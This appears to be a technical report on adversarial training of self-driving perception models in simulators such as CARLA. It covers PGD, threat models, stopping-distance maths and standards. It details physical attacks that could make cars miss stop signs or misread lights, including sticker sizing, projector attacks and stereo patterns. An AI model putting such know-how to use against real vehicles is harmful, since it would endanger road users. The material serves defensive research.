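# Adversarial training of driving perception models in simulation

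## What it means to train a driving model against attacks in a simulator

A self-driving car's perception model is a neural network that turns sensor data into a description of the scene, such as which objects are there, how far away they are and where the lane runs. The data comes from cameras and, on many cars, laser scanners and radar. Other software uses the description to plan a path and control the steering, throttle and brake. The perception model and this software together make up the driving agent.

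An attacker can cause errors in a driving perception model's output by putting a specially designed pattern on a shirt, a sign or the road surface. In adversarial training, which is a defence against this, the developer computes attacks against the model during training and trains it on them with the correct labels. In a driving simulator, the developer can put the patterns on simulated objects and watch how the car behaves, without printing anything or endangering anyone.

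### From the camera image to the brakes

Perception models for driving perform several tasks. Detection puts a box around each object and labels it. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as road or pedestrian. Depth estimation gives every pixel a distance, and lane detection traces the edges of the lane.

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the open-source driving simulator of the same name and a simple driving agent in which it is easy to trace how a perception error affects the pedals. A segmentation network sorts pixels into five classes. The agent uses this output to estimate the car's own lane and build a mask of obstacles. A rule-based planner then picks one of five states, such as road-following or hazard-stop, and outputs waypoints, the positions the car should reach in the next moments. Finally, a standard controller called a PID controller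 corrects the car's course based on the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

If a pattern on the asphalt makes the network label empty road as a moving object, the planner switches to hazard-stop and the car brakes unnecessarily. If the network labels a pedestrian as road, the planner stays in road-following and the controller keeps aiming for its cruising speed of 20 km/h. A misplaced lane marking shifts the waypoints, which changes the steering. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li et al., 2025) found that such errors do not always change how the car drives, because PID controllers and GPS-based rules in some agents can overrule a manipulated prediction.

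The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes newer agents that train perception, prediction and planning together to improve the final driving plan. Many of these agents still compute an internal description of the scene, so their perception can still be attacked, but its errors may reach the planner as numbers inside a network rather than as a list of bounding boxes.

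The standard score for detection is average precision, which Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) describe in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*. The detector returns boxes, each with a confidence score, and the tester keeps those above some threshold. A kept box is correct if its overlap with a true box (the area the two share, divided by the area they cover together) exceeds a limit, typically 0.5. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an overlap of exactly 0.5. Precision is the share of kept boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Varying the confidence threshold traces a curve of precision against recall, and average precision is the area under that curve. Its mean over all object classes is called "mAP".

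*Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) lists the usual measures for depth estimation. If a pixel shows something 20 m away and the model places it at 26 m, the absolute error is 6 m and the relative error is 0.3. Testers average the absolute or relative errors over the image, or take the root of the mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight. They also measure the share of pixels whose estimate is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, which would exclude this pixel because its estimate is off by a factor of 1.3.

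Such averages are fine for measuring clean performance, which is how well a model does when nobody attacks it, but they can hide an attack. Suppose a car ahead fills 2% of the image, and a pattern changes the car's estimated distance from a correct 20 m to 40 m. If the rest of the depth map is unchanged, the mean absolute error rises by only 0.4 m. A tester therefore also needs the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reaches a stated goal.

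### Adversarial examples, patches and textures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls presenting such inputs to a trained model an evasion attack and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training. NIST mentions cases in which a model mistook stop signs for speed limit signs and cars swerved into opposing lanes.

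NIST describes the altered input as similar to the original, and much of the early research dealt with changes too small to notice. Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, did not keep the changes hard to notice. They optimised a visible pattern that anyone can print and add to any scene, and it made image classifiers ignore the other items in the picture and report the class the attacker had chosen. An adversarial patch is such a pattern confined to one area. An adversarial texture covers most of an object's surface, such as a whole T-shirt or car body, so it stays in view from more sides. To use either one, an attacker must be able to print the pattern, reach the object and leave the pattern in place.

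### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The usual formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[W(\theta,x,y)\big],\qquad W(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

In this formula, $x$ is an image and $y$ is the correct answer for it. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image, chosen from the set of allowed changes $\mathcal{S}$. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model is, given its weights $\theta$. The inner maximum, $W$, is the highest loss the attacker can cause on this one image, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of $W$ over images and answers drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimum means that the developer looks for the weights that make this average as low as possible.

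Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it in small steps:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has left the allowed set back into it. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a maximum perturbation of 8 brightness levels per colour value.

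If an image value is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, the attack may move it anywhere between 92 and 108, starting from a random point in that range, such as 105. If the gradient there is +0.003, its sign is +1, and the value rises by 2 to 107. Another such step would take it to 109, which is outside the budget, so the projection sets it to 108. A neighbouring value moves down by 2 whether its gradient is −0.4 or −0.001, because only the sign matters. Each step updates every value in the image at once. After the seventh step, the developer treats the result as an ordinary training image with its correct label $y$ and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it. Each weight update therefore takes about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

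The same formula applies to a patch, but with a different set $\mathcal{S}$. The perturbation $\delta$ is zero outside the patch and can change the pixels inside it to any printable colour. A limit on the patch's area replaces the limit of 8 levels.

The formula is attractive because no allowed attack works if the loss stays low for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$. PGD finds a strong attack, but a stronger one may exist. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. This is good evidence that PGD is reliable for small changes to small photographs. The result is less certain to carry over to a texture on a car, where $\mathcal{S}$ has a different shape and the camera moves.

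Shortcuts in the inner step can ruin the result. When Mądry and colleagues trained against a one-step attack with a large perturbation budget, the networks overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD. Networks that were too small predicted the same class for every input when trained against PGD. Even successful runs reduced accuracy on clean images. Their wider CIFAR10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training, while the adversarially trained version reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Those figures are from 2017, but a drop in clean accuracy is worth checking for in any adversarially trained model.

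Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, applied the adversarial training objective to end-to-end driving models. They also perturbed the inputs of the inner modules for tracking, mapping, motion, occupancy and planning. Someone at the roadside cannot directly change the values passed between modules, so for road attacks, perturbing them is best understood as a training technique rather than a simulated attack.

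### What a simulator adds to a dataset

A photograph in a dataset shows a scene from one viewpoint and in one lighting condition. A developer can paste a pattern onto an object in the photograph, but cannot view that object from other angles or in the rain.

In the CARLA simulator, a server runs and renders the world, while a client program sends steering, throttle and brake commands and receives sensor readings. The client can also reset the world, move the cameras, and change the weather and traffic density. The first version had two towns, one for training and one for testing, and 18 combinations of lighting and weather. It also provided exact depth, a class for every pixel, and the position and bounding box of every moving object. Exact labels matter because adversarial training needs the correct label $y$ for an image designed to mislead the model. Since the simulator placed the stop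 sign, it can label the sign correctly even when an attack changes the sign's texture.

Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, built a data-collection tool on CARLA that reproduces a scene from a configuration file and a random seed, so a researcher can change one factor and keep the rest constant. The tool renders an adversarial patch as part of the scene, with the shadows and lighting that a pasted patch lacks. They tested a defence that removes patches by masking out the static background. It worked with a fixed camera, but the patch survived the masking when they added a slight camera movement. They also optimised a patch against an object tracker on one, five and ten simulated videos, and the ten-video patch generalised best. Both demonstrations are a few pictures without success rates, but the first gives reason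 for caution about defences tested under a single condition.

The newer of CARLA's two branches runs on the game engine Unreal Engine 5.5 and produces better images. Its first release notes, *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024), list a peak speed of around 24 frames a second, weather fixed to daylight, and texture changes on only some objects. The older branch keeps the weather controls, and its later update added a way to re-render real scenes from recorded sensor data (MattRoweEAIF, 2025, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*).

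### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The main difference between a simulator and a dataset is that in a simulator, the model's outputs can move the car and so change what the camera records next. A test that works this way is called closed-loop. In an open-loop test, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines it, the model runs on fixed scenarios and its actions do not affect future states. Open-loop tests use few resources and are repeatable, but they cannot measure errors that build up or whether the car recovers from one.

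How well an open-loop test predicts closed-loop driving depends on the metric. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for the same planners in both kinds of test. For seven planners, the distance between the planned path and a recorded human path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score, which is indistinguishable from no relation with so few data points. UniAD had the smallest distance error but the second-worst driving score. An open-loop score based on collisions, staying on the road and progress had a much stronger correlation with the driving score, 0.90 over eight planners. But one very cautious planner fell from third place on that open-loop score to fifth in the closed-loop ranking, which penalizes slow driving.

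Nobody was attacking those planners, so the numbers do not transfer directly, but the reasoning does. A pattern that hides a stop sign from the detector in 30% of frames achieves nothing if the planner brakes after a single detection, but it may send the car through the junction if the planner waits for ten detections in a row. Once the car slows down or turns, the pattern also appears at distances and angles that the recording did not contain.

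A test in a simulator can still be open-loop. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), which studies pedestrians wearing adversarial T-shirts, reports a model-level evaluation in CARLA that checks only the detector's output and ignores steering and braking. It reports a separate system-level evaluation of what the car does. Readers should check which kind of evaluation a "tested in CARLA" claim refers to. Guan and colleagues note that even closed-loop results remain tied to the simulator's version of the world.

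### The 2019 proposal

The case for running these attacks in CARLA goes back to *Towards the Realistic Evaluation of Evasion Attacks using CARLA* (Cornelius, Martin and colleagues, 2019), a short talk proposal from Intel and Georgia Tech. The team had already printed a T-shirt that caused an object detector to classify its wearer as a bird with 98% confidence. This had taken repeated rounds of designing, printing and testing, and they wanted a faster way to try a pattern against real-world conditions. They also valued CARLA's repeatable scenes, which would let them see how well an attack worked as conditions changed.

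In the first trials, the T-shirt pattern still worked when copied onto a simulated pedestrian, but only from a limited set of camera positions. A full-shirt pattern optimised inside CARLA worked from different positions and from further away.

They conceded that an attacker might find it easier to knock a stop sign over, but warned against underestimating the methods attackers will use. Adversarial training was the most successful defence they knew of, but they thought it unclear whether it could scale to attacks like theirs.

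### The order of work

This report covers attacks that use deceptive appearance to make the perception model misread a scene, even when traffic behaves normally. "Adversarial training" has a second meaning in driving research, in which the attacker controls how other road users behave. For example, in *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) train a driving policy against simulated vehicles whose trajectories a generator has made dangerous but still avoidable.

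The work has six steps, and each depends on the one before.

1. Write the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. This fixes the set $\mathcal{S}$.
2. Choose a simulator that can show the attacks in $\mathcal{S}$, and decide how to place them in the scene.
3. Compute the attacks.
4. Train the perception model on them, and keep an eye on clean performance.
5. Put the trained model back into the driving agent and test it in a full closed-loop drive, against new attacks that someone has designed with knowledge of the defence.
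6. Compare with the road. The difference between an effect in the simulator and the same effect on a real vehicle is the simulation-to-road gap, and it has to be measured for the attack and the defence separately.

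## Stating what the attacker can do

A threat model is ready for use when two testers who read it would agree on whether any proposed attack is allowed and whether it worked. "The attacker may put stickers on traffic signs" is too vague because it doesn't limit the sticker's size or define what mistake the car must make for the attack to count as a success.

### The parts of a threat model

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe attackers by their goal, their knowledge, the actions open to them and whether they move before or after the defender. An attack on a road also has a time and a place. A complete entry for a sticker on a stop sign could look like this:

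| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | The car crosses the stop line at more than 20 km/h |
| Knowledge | The attacker has the detector's weights and knows how the developer trained it, but has not seen the planner's code |
| Access | Ten minutes alone with the sign, none with the car |
| Budget | One matt sticker of at most 20 × 20 cm, in printable colours, anywhere on the sign's face |
| Time and place | One junction with a sign 0.6 m wide, dry road, daylight, approach at 50 km/h |
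| Changes after placement | None |

The attacker's goal is an event on the road. Making the detector fail may not cause that event, because the car may still brake. The attacker therefore also has a goal for the detector's output. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, distinguish hiding attacks, which make a real sign undetectable, from appearing attacks, which make the detector report a sign that is not there. These two types of attack need very different amounts of success, as the braking example below shows.

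NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to send the model inputs and read its outputs, and a grey-box attacker knows something in between, such as the architecture but not the weights. NIST studies white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case, which is a good reason for developers to assume a white-box attacker. An attacker without the weights can still compute a pattern on a similar public model and hope that it transfers, but this is unreliable. Wang and colleagues tested sticker attacks of this kind on cars from four of the best-selling brands in the United States. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car, 28 had no effect. The other two worked every time, although for one such case the original paper had reported a success rate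 below 20%. The success or failure of a black-box attack on one car is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on another.

NIST also lists six attacker capabilities: control over training data, the model, test data, labels or source code, and query access to the model. An attacker at the roadside controls only the test data, and only by changing the scene in front of the camera. Wong and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who has white-box access to the image model and can use one printed patch but cannot alter GPS or laser readings.

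The last row of the table depends on what "adaptive" means. For judging a defence, an attack is adaptive if it was designed with knowledge of that defence. The sticker in the example is adaptive in this sense, although some papers would call it "non-adaptive" because the attacker cannot alter the pattern once it is up. Gilmer and colleagues explain that the order of moves matters because, if the attacker has to commit first, the attack is just another distribution of images, which the developer can sample and train on. A car maker releases its model before the attacker studies it, so the threat model should give the attacker the second move.

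### Deriving the goal from a hazard

The 20 km/h in the example comes from a calculation about braking. A car at speed $v$ with reaction time $t_r$ and braking deceleration $b$ needs this distance to stop:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, a reaction time of 0.5 s uses up 6.9 m. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 16.1 m, so the car needs about 23 m in all. If the detector first reports the sign at a shorter distance $d$, but early enough for the car to begin braking, the car reaches the line at this speed:

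$$v_{\text{line}}=\sqrt{v^2-2b\,(d-v\,t_r)}$$

If the car first detects the sign at 15 m, it has only 8.1 m left for braking and crosses the line at about 35 km/h, the speed at which it would hit a pedestrian standing there. The first few metres of delay add most of this speed. If the first detection is at 20 m, only 3 m late, the car already crosses the line at about 22 km/h. An attacker therefore only needs to delay the first detection until the car is about 20 m away to reach the goal in the table.

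How long the attack must last depends on how far away the detector would otherwise have found the sign. If that distance is 45 m, the sticker has to work until the car is 20 m away. At 50 km/h this takes 1.8 s, or 36 images from a camera that records 20 a second.

Whether the sticker must hide the sign in all 36 images depends on the driving agent's memory. Wang and colleagues found that commercial sign recognition commonly stores a sign's type and position from the first detection until the car has passed it. A hiding attack then has to succeed whenever a detection could occur. If the sticker hides the sign in 95% of images, and the images are independent, the chance of hiding it in all 36 is $0.95^{36}$, about 16%. Neighbouring images look alike, so failures cluster and the real chance is higher, but a 95% success rate per image still overstates the danger. Wang and colleagues recomputed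 the success rates of published hiding attacks with this memory included, and some that had been reported as roughly 50 to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

In an appearing attack, by contrast, a pattern that produces a false stop sign in only 5% of images has, under the same assumption, an 84% chance of producing at least one in 36 images. The hazard in this case is a rear-end collision. If the car ahead brakes to a halt, a driver following at the same speed, with a reaction time of 1.5 s and equally good brakes, needs a gap of at least 21 m to avoid hitting it, and many drivers leave less. A brief deception can be enough to start such braking. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) triggered an emergency stop with half a second of false depth.

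The same geometry limits how much detail a pattern can carry. An object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ appears $fW/Z$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With $f=1{,}000$, a sign 0.6 m wide is about 26 pixels wide at 23 m and 13 pixels wide at 45 m. The 20 cm sticker is about 9 pixels wide at 23 m and between 4 and 5 at 45 m.

Each pixel at 45 m covers 45 mm of the sign, so finer print blurs into an average colour. An attacker who wants the sticker to work over the whole approach can design only a grid of roughly four by four coloured squares, since finer detail starts to matter closer in. A developer who computes high-resolution patches on close-up images is training against detail that the camera cannot resolve at the distance where the car has to decide. A longer lens gives the attacker more pixels. A wet road reduces the number because the car needs more distance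 to stop. If braking drops to 3 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 39 m, where the whole sign is 15 pixels wide.

### The budget as a set of scenes

The table can be turned into mathematics by dividing the scene's parameters in two. Let $a$ stand for what the attacker chooses, and $e$ for everything else, such as the weather, the approach speed and the other traffic. For the sticker, $a=(T,p,\varphi)$: a texture $T$, a position $p$ on the sign and a rotation $\varphi$. The budget is the set $\mathcal{A}$ of all choices in which every colour in $T$ is printable, each side measures at most 0.2 m and the whole sticker lies on the sign's face. The attacker's problem is then

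$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;\mathbb{E}_{e\sim P}\big[G_\theta(a,e)\big]$$

where $P$ is the distribution of conditions at the junction, $\theta$ are the model's weights, and $G_\theta$ is 1 if the car crosses the line at more than 20 km/h and 0 if it does not. The expected value is the attack success rate.

A pixel-norm bound, such as the limit of 8 levels per colour value that Mądry and colleagues used, defines a different set of allowed changes. On a camera with 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, the attacker can change all 6.2 million colour values, and differently in each image, but each only slightly. The sticker covers about 76 pixels at 23 m and can turn any of them from white to black. The same print appears in every image, so its appearance in one determines its appearance in the next. Neither set contains the other, so a model that does well under the pixel bound may still do badly against stickers.

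Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to recognise handwritten digits. It was then the best known defence under a pixel bound on those images, and nobody had broken it within that bound. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, leaving the digit easy to read, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing one straight line across the image also fooled it, after a median of six attempts and without any knowledge of the model. Gilmer and colleagues add that a norm is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hard to see but counts as a large change under any of the usual norms.

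A pixel bound on the printed pattern can still be useful as a rough limit for an attacker who wants to avoid notice. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) limited patches in CARLA to changes of 8 levels and still cut a detector's average precision from 43.29% to 4.22%, compared with 0% for patches without a limit. They also printed six photographs with changes of at most 4 levels and photographed the prints. The classifier had recognised five of the six originals but got all of the altered ones wrong. Six images is a small sample, but faint patterns can evidently survive being printed and photographed.

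Writing the budget as a set also helps check later results. An attacker allowed stickers up to 30 cm can use any sticker allowed under a 20 cm limit, so the attacker's best success rate cannot be lower with the larger limit. If a test shows a lower rate, the search under the larger limit stopped too early. Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion and found it in several published defences.

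The set also shows what an attacker gains from being able to change the pattern during the drive. Such an attacker picks $a$ after seeing the conditions $e$, which swaps the order of the maximum and the average:

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbb{E}_{e}\big[G_\theta(a,e)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{e}\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}G_\theta(a,e)\Big]$$

A printed sticker has only one pattern, which has to work both on a cloudy morning and in low evening sun, while a screen or projector can show a different pattern for each.

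### Scenic

The distribution $P$ needs to be as explicit as the budget. Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues introduced Scenic in 2019 for this purpose. It is a programming language in which each program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and it works with several simulators, CARLA among them. The stop-sign example might begin like this, with `StopSign` as a class that the developer has defined:

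```
ego = new Car on road
sign = new StopSign offset by Range(3, 4) @ Range(60, 80),
    facing Range(170, 190) deg relative to ego.heading,
    with stickerX Range(-0.1, 0.1),
    with stickerY Range(-0.1, 0.1)
other = new Car on road
require (distance from sign to other) > 10
```

The first line puts the test car at a random point on the road. The second puts the sign 3 to 4 m to the right and 60 to 80 m ahead, so that the drive includes the whole stretch where the sticker has to work. `Range` picks a number uniformly at random between two limits. The sign faces the car to within 10 degrees, and the sticker's centre lies within 10 cm of the middle of the sign. The last line discards any scene with another car within 10 m of the sign. Later versions of Scenic can also describe how vehicles and pedestrians behave over time.

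A Scenic program lets another team draw scenes from the same distribution and see what a test left out. If the program never draws a low sun, the result doesn't apply to those conditions. But Scenic samples at random, unlike an attacker. Random draws may cover two position values quite well, but they have no realistic chance of finding the most effective texture. The developer should therefore use Scenic to specify the conditions $e$ and the limits on placement, and an optimiser to find the texture.

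### What each kind of attack permits

Six families of attack appear often in research on driving. They differ in what the attacker can change and what the attacker needs to make that change.

| Family | What may change | Main limit | What the attacker needs | Changes during the drive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded pixel noise | Every colour value of the image | A few brightness levels per value | Access to the camera's data | Yes, in every image |
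| Patch | Colours within one area | Area and printable colours | To reach the surface once | No, unless on a screen or a moving carrier |
| Full texture | Colours on most of an object | The object's shape and printable colours | To own or repaint the object | No, but it moves with the object |
| Projected light | Light added to a surface | Projector power against daylight | A line of sight to the surface | Yes |
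| Stereo pattern | Apparent distance of an obstacle | Spacing of the repeats | To place a repeating pattern in view | Depends on the carrier |
| Blur or interference | The whole image, at the sensor | Strength and range of the source | A sound or radio source near the car | Yes, on and off |

Bounded pixel noise is the hardest attack to justify on a road, because someone who can rewrite the camera's data already has access to the car's electronics and may well have simpler ways to cause a crash. It is also the easiest to compute, and it is still useful for comparing training methods as long as nobody presents it as a roadside attack.

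The limits on detail worked out above apply to both patches and textures, but a texture has far more area. At 23 m, a car body 1.8 m wide is 78 pixels across, while the sticker is 9. The texture also has to work from behind, from the side and around curves, so the attacker has a larger budget but must handle more conditions.

A projector can brighten a surface but cannot darken it, so most projections on a red stop sign come out reddish, whereas a sticker can be black or white (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2020, *SLAP*). The attack's strength also depends on the ambient light. A 2,000-lumen projector lighting one square metre adds 2,000 lux, which is easily visible in an office at about 500 lux but almost invisible on a sunny day at about 18,000 lux. If all of that light fell on the 0.3 m² face of the sign in the paper's example, it would add about 6,700 lux, still well below sunlight.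 In favourable light, the attack hid the sign in over 99% of camera images. A threat model for projected light should therefore state the ambient light in lux, because "daylight" covers both a dull winter afternoon, when the attack might work, and a bright noon, when it would not.

Stereo cameras measure depth by finding the same point in two images and comparing its position. The difference in position, or disparity, is $fB/Z$, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the distance between the cameras and $Z$ is the depth of the point. With $f=1{,}000$ and cameras 12 cm apart, an obstacle 10 m away has a disparity of 12 pixels. If a repeating pattern leads the software to match a stripe with its neighbour, 4 pixels off, the disparity becomes 8 pixels and the estimated distance 15 m. The attacker does not need a neural network to design such a pattern, so keeping a model's weights secret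 does not prevent the attack.

Blur and interference attacks act on the camera and leave the scene unchanged. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) simulates sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabiliser and radio signals that put coloured strips across the picture. A budget for such attacks would naturally limit the strength of the disturbance and the share of images it affects. In a simulator, the developer applies these effects after rendering, as with pixel noise, but applies patches, textures and light to objects in the scene.

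### What standards and laws require

Car makers already have to analyse threats. Most of the official methods could cover a deceptive sticker, but none specifies the attacker's budget, the distances or the success criterion.

ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, has the most detailed procedure. The analyst lists assets, such as the output of the sign detector, and the property of each that an attacker could damage, such as its integrity. The analyst then identifies the threat scenarios, the harm each would do to safety, finances, operation or privacy, and the paths by which an attacker could bring them about. The analyst rates how feasible each path is and combines this with the harm into a risk value from 1 to 5. One common way of rating feasibility considers the time the attack takes and the expertise, knowledge of the system, window of opportunity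 and equipment it requires. A sticker attack rates as easy on equipment and opportunity, because it needs a printer and a public road, but harder on expertise, because it needs a specialist in machine learning. These factors measure the attacker's effort but not how often the attack works, from what distance and for how many images, which a developer has to add before anyone can test the scenario.

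UN Regulation 155, adopted in 2020, requires this kind of analysis before a new vehicle type can be approved in the countries that apply it. The manufacturer must run a certified cybersecurity management system and assess the risks for each vehicle type. An annex lists threats that the assessment must consider, most of which concern servers, communication channels, software updates and the vehicle's own data and code. The entry closest to an adversarial patch is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. The manufacturer must also consider any other relevant risk, so the regulation arguably covers deceptive patterns, but an assessor who relies on the list could overlook them.

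Another standard, ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken but its specification or performance is insufficient, including sensing that is not good enough for the situation. Its scope excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. On a plain reading, graffiti that happens to make a detector misread a sign falls under ISO 21448, while the same marks sprayed to cause the misreading fall under ISO/SAE 21434. A revision, for which ISO started a working-draft study in July 2026, has the same exclusions. Developers can easily overlook deliberate attacks of this kind, since the safety team hands attacks to the security team, and the security team looks for intrusions into electronics, which a sticker on a sign does not require.

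ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 21448 and the older functional-safety standard ISO 26262 to AI. It contains methods for deriving a model's safety requirements, managing datasets and testing, including a comparison of virtual and physical tests. It does not cover hazard and risk analysis, because it relies on the vehicle-level work done under those two standards. Its published scope covers unsafe behaviour due to insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, but does not mention deliberate deception. A team that has derived the hazard elsewhere could use the ISO/PAS 8800 requirements process for the stopping-distance example.

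The NIST taxonomy deals directly with adversarial examples, including printed ones that must still work when distance, angle and lighting change, and NIST recommends testing defences against strong adaptive attacks. But the taxonomy covers every use of machine learning, from spam filters to medicine, so it doesn't specify vehicle speeds or pattern sizes.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the most explicit legal text. It requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It does not apply directly to cars, because Article 2 exempts AI in type-approved vehicles from most of the Act. Instead, the Act changes the EU's vehicle-approval regulations so that the Commission must take such requirements into account when it writes further rules for AI safety components.

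### Would anyone bother?

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that many of the attackers in this literature could exist. They looked for a real product whose attacker would have to make changes too small for anyone to notice, and did not find one. One of their main examples is the stop sign. Someone who wants cars to ignore it can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Stop signs also blow over in the wind, so developers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

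NIST describes attacks on another kind of system, a commercial detector of phishing pages. Researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

The objection becomes more serious when a defence lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can also just wait for the model to make an ordinary mistake, and that many defences make such mistakes more common. If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by $c$ points and raises accuracy under attack by $g$ points, it reduces total errors only when the share of attacked inputs exceeds $c/(c+g)$. In the CIFAR10 results of Mądry and colleagues, $c$ is 7.9 points and $g$ is at most 45.8, so attackers would have to attack at least 15% of all images, which is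 far more than on any road.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with this way of counting and says so in it. For security, it matters whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and a count of errors measures none of this. An attacker can choose the junction and the moment at which an error does most harm. Goodfellow thinks it is too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. For driving, this is a reason to weigh errors by their consequences, such as the speed at the stop line. It also means that a drop in pedestrian detection on clean inputs is a safety drawback of the defence.

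*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) grants that an attacker could also cover or knock down a stop sign, but notes that this would fool some human drivers too, and leaves it to the threat model whether such drastic changes count. A missing sign is likely to attract attention, whereas people may overlook a sticker. This advantage is limited because the sticker has to be in place before the victim arrives, and according to *The Outline of Deception* (2025), keeping it there for long without anyone noticing is a significant challenge. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes to solve this with patterns that people take for advertising or street art but a sign detector identifies as a traffic sign.

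Lovisotto and colleagues accept that a permanent patch on a sign amounts to removing the sign. They instead use a projector, which an attacker can switch on for one particular car and which leaves nothing behind. The attack in *Dynamic Deception* offers similar control, since it depends on several pedestrians in patterned T-shirts standing together and ends when they move apart. Controlling the timing is an advantage over putting a bag on the sign only if the attacker has a specific victim in mind, and the threat model should then include that aim.

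The objection is much weaker against attacks that do more than hide a sign. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) made detectors report red lights as green by putting a printed patch underneath, which an attacker could not achieve by taking the light down. They tested printed patches on real traffic lights in a laboratory and a test area. Obstacles are another exception. Removing a stop sign has the same effect as hiding it, but an attacker who wants the victim to hit a parked car has to leave the car in place and make the detector miss it.

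A developer can add a row to the threat model for the easiest ordinary way to cause the same harm as the attack. For the sticker on the stop sign, that would be a plastic bag over the sign. A map that records where stop signs are, or a planner that slows down at unmarked junctions, would probably be a better defense against both than adversarial training. The case for adversarial training is stronger when it is hard to find an ordinary way to cause the same harm, as when an attack makes the model classify a red light as green or fail to detect a parked car.

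## Choosing a simulator and placing the attack in the scene

A simulator suits a threat model if it can produce the scenes the threat model describes. To train against the sticker on the stop sign, a developer has to put a chosen pattern on one particular sign, keep it there as the car approaches and get a correct label with every image. The simulator should also be fast, because training takes many thousands of images. Computing the attack is much easier if the simulator also supplies gradients, which measure how much each pixel changes when the pattern's colours change slightly. For the final test, the simulator also has to run in a closed loop.

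### Three kinds of simulator

A game engine, such as the one in CARLA, draws the scene from 3D models that people built. A reconstruction is a 3D scene that software computes from recordings of a real drive and can render from new positions. A learned generator is a neural network that produces the camera images directly, either by predicting what comes next (a world model) or by following a layout of lanes and vehicles.

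| | Game engine | Reconstruction | Learned generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Visibly artificial | Close to a photograph near the recorded route | Close to a photograph, but details can change between images |
| Changes to the scene | Objects, textures, weather | Objects, with extra work; lighting is hard to change | Layout, weather and style, but no exact texture |
| Labels | Computed from the scene | The recording's annotations, plus the positions of inserted objects | The requested layout, which the image may not match |
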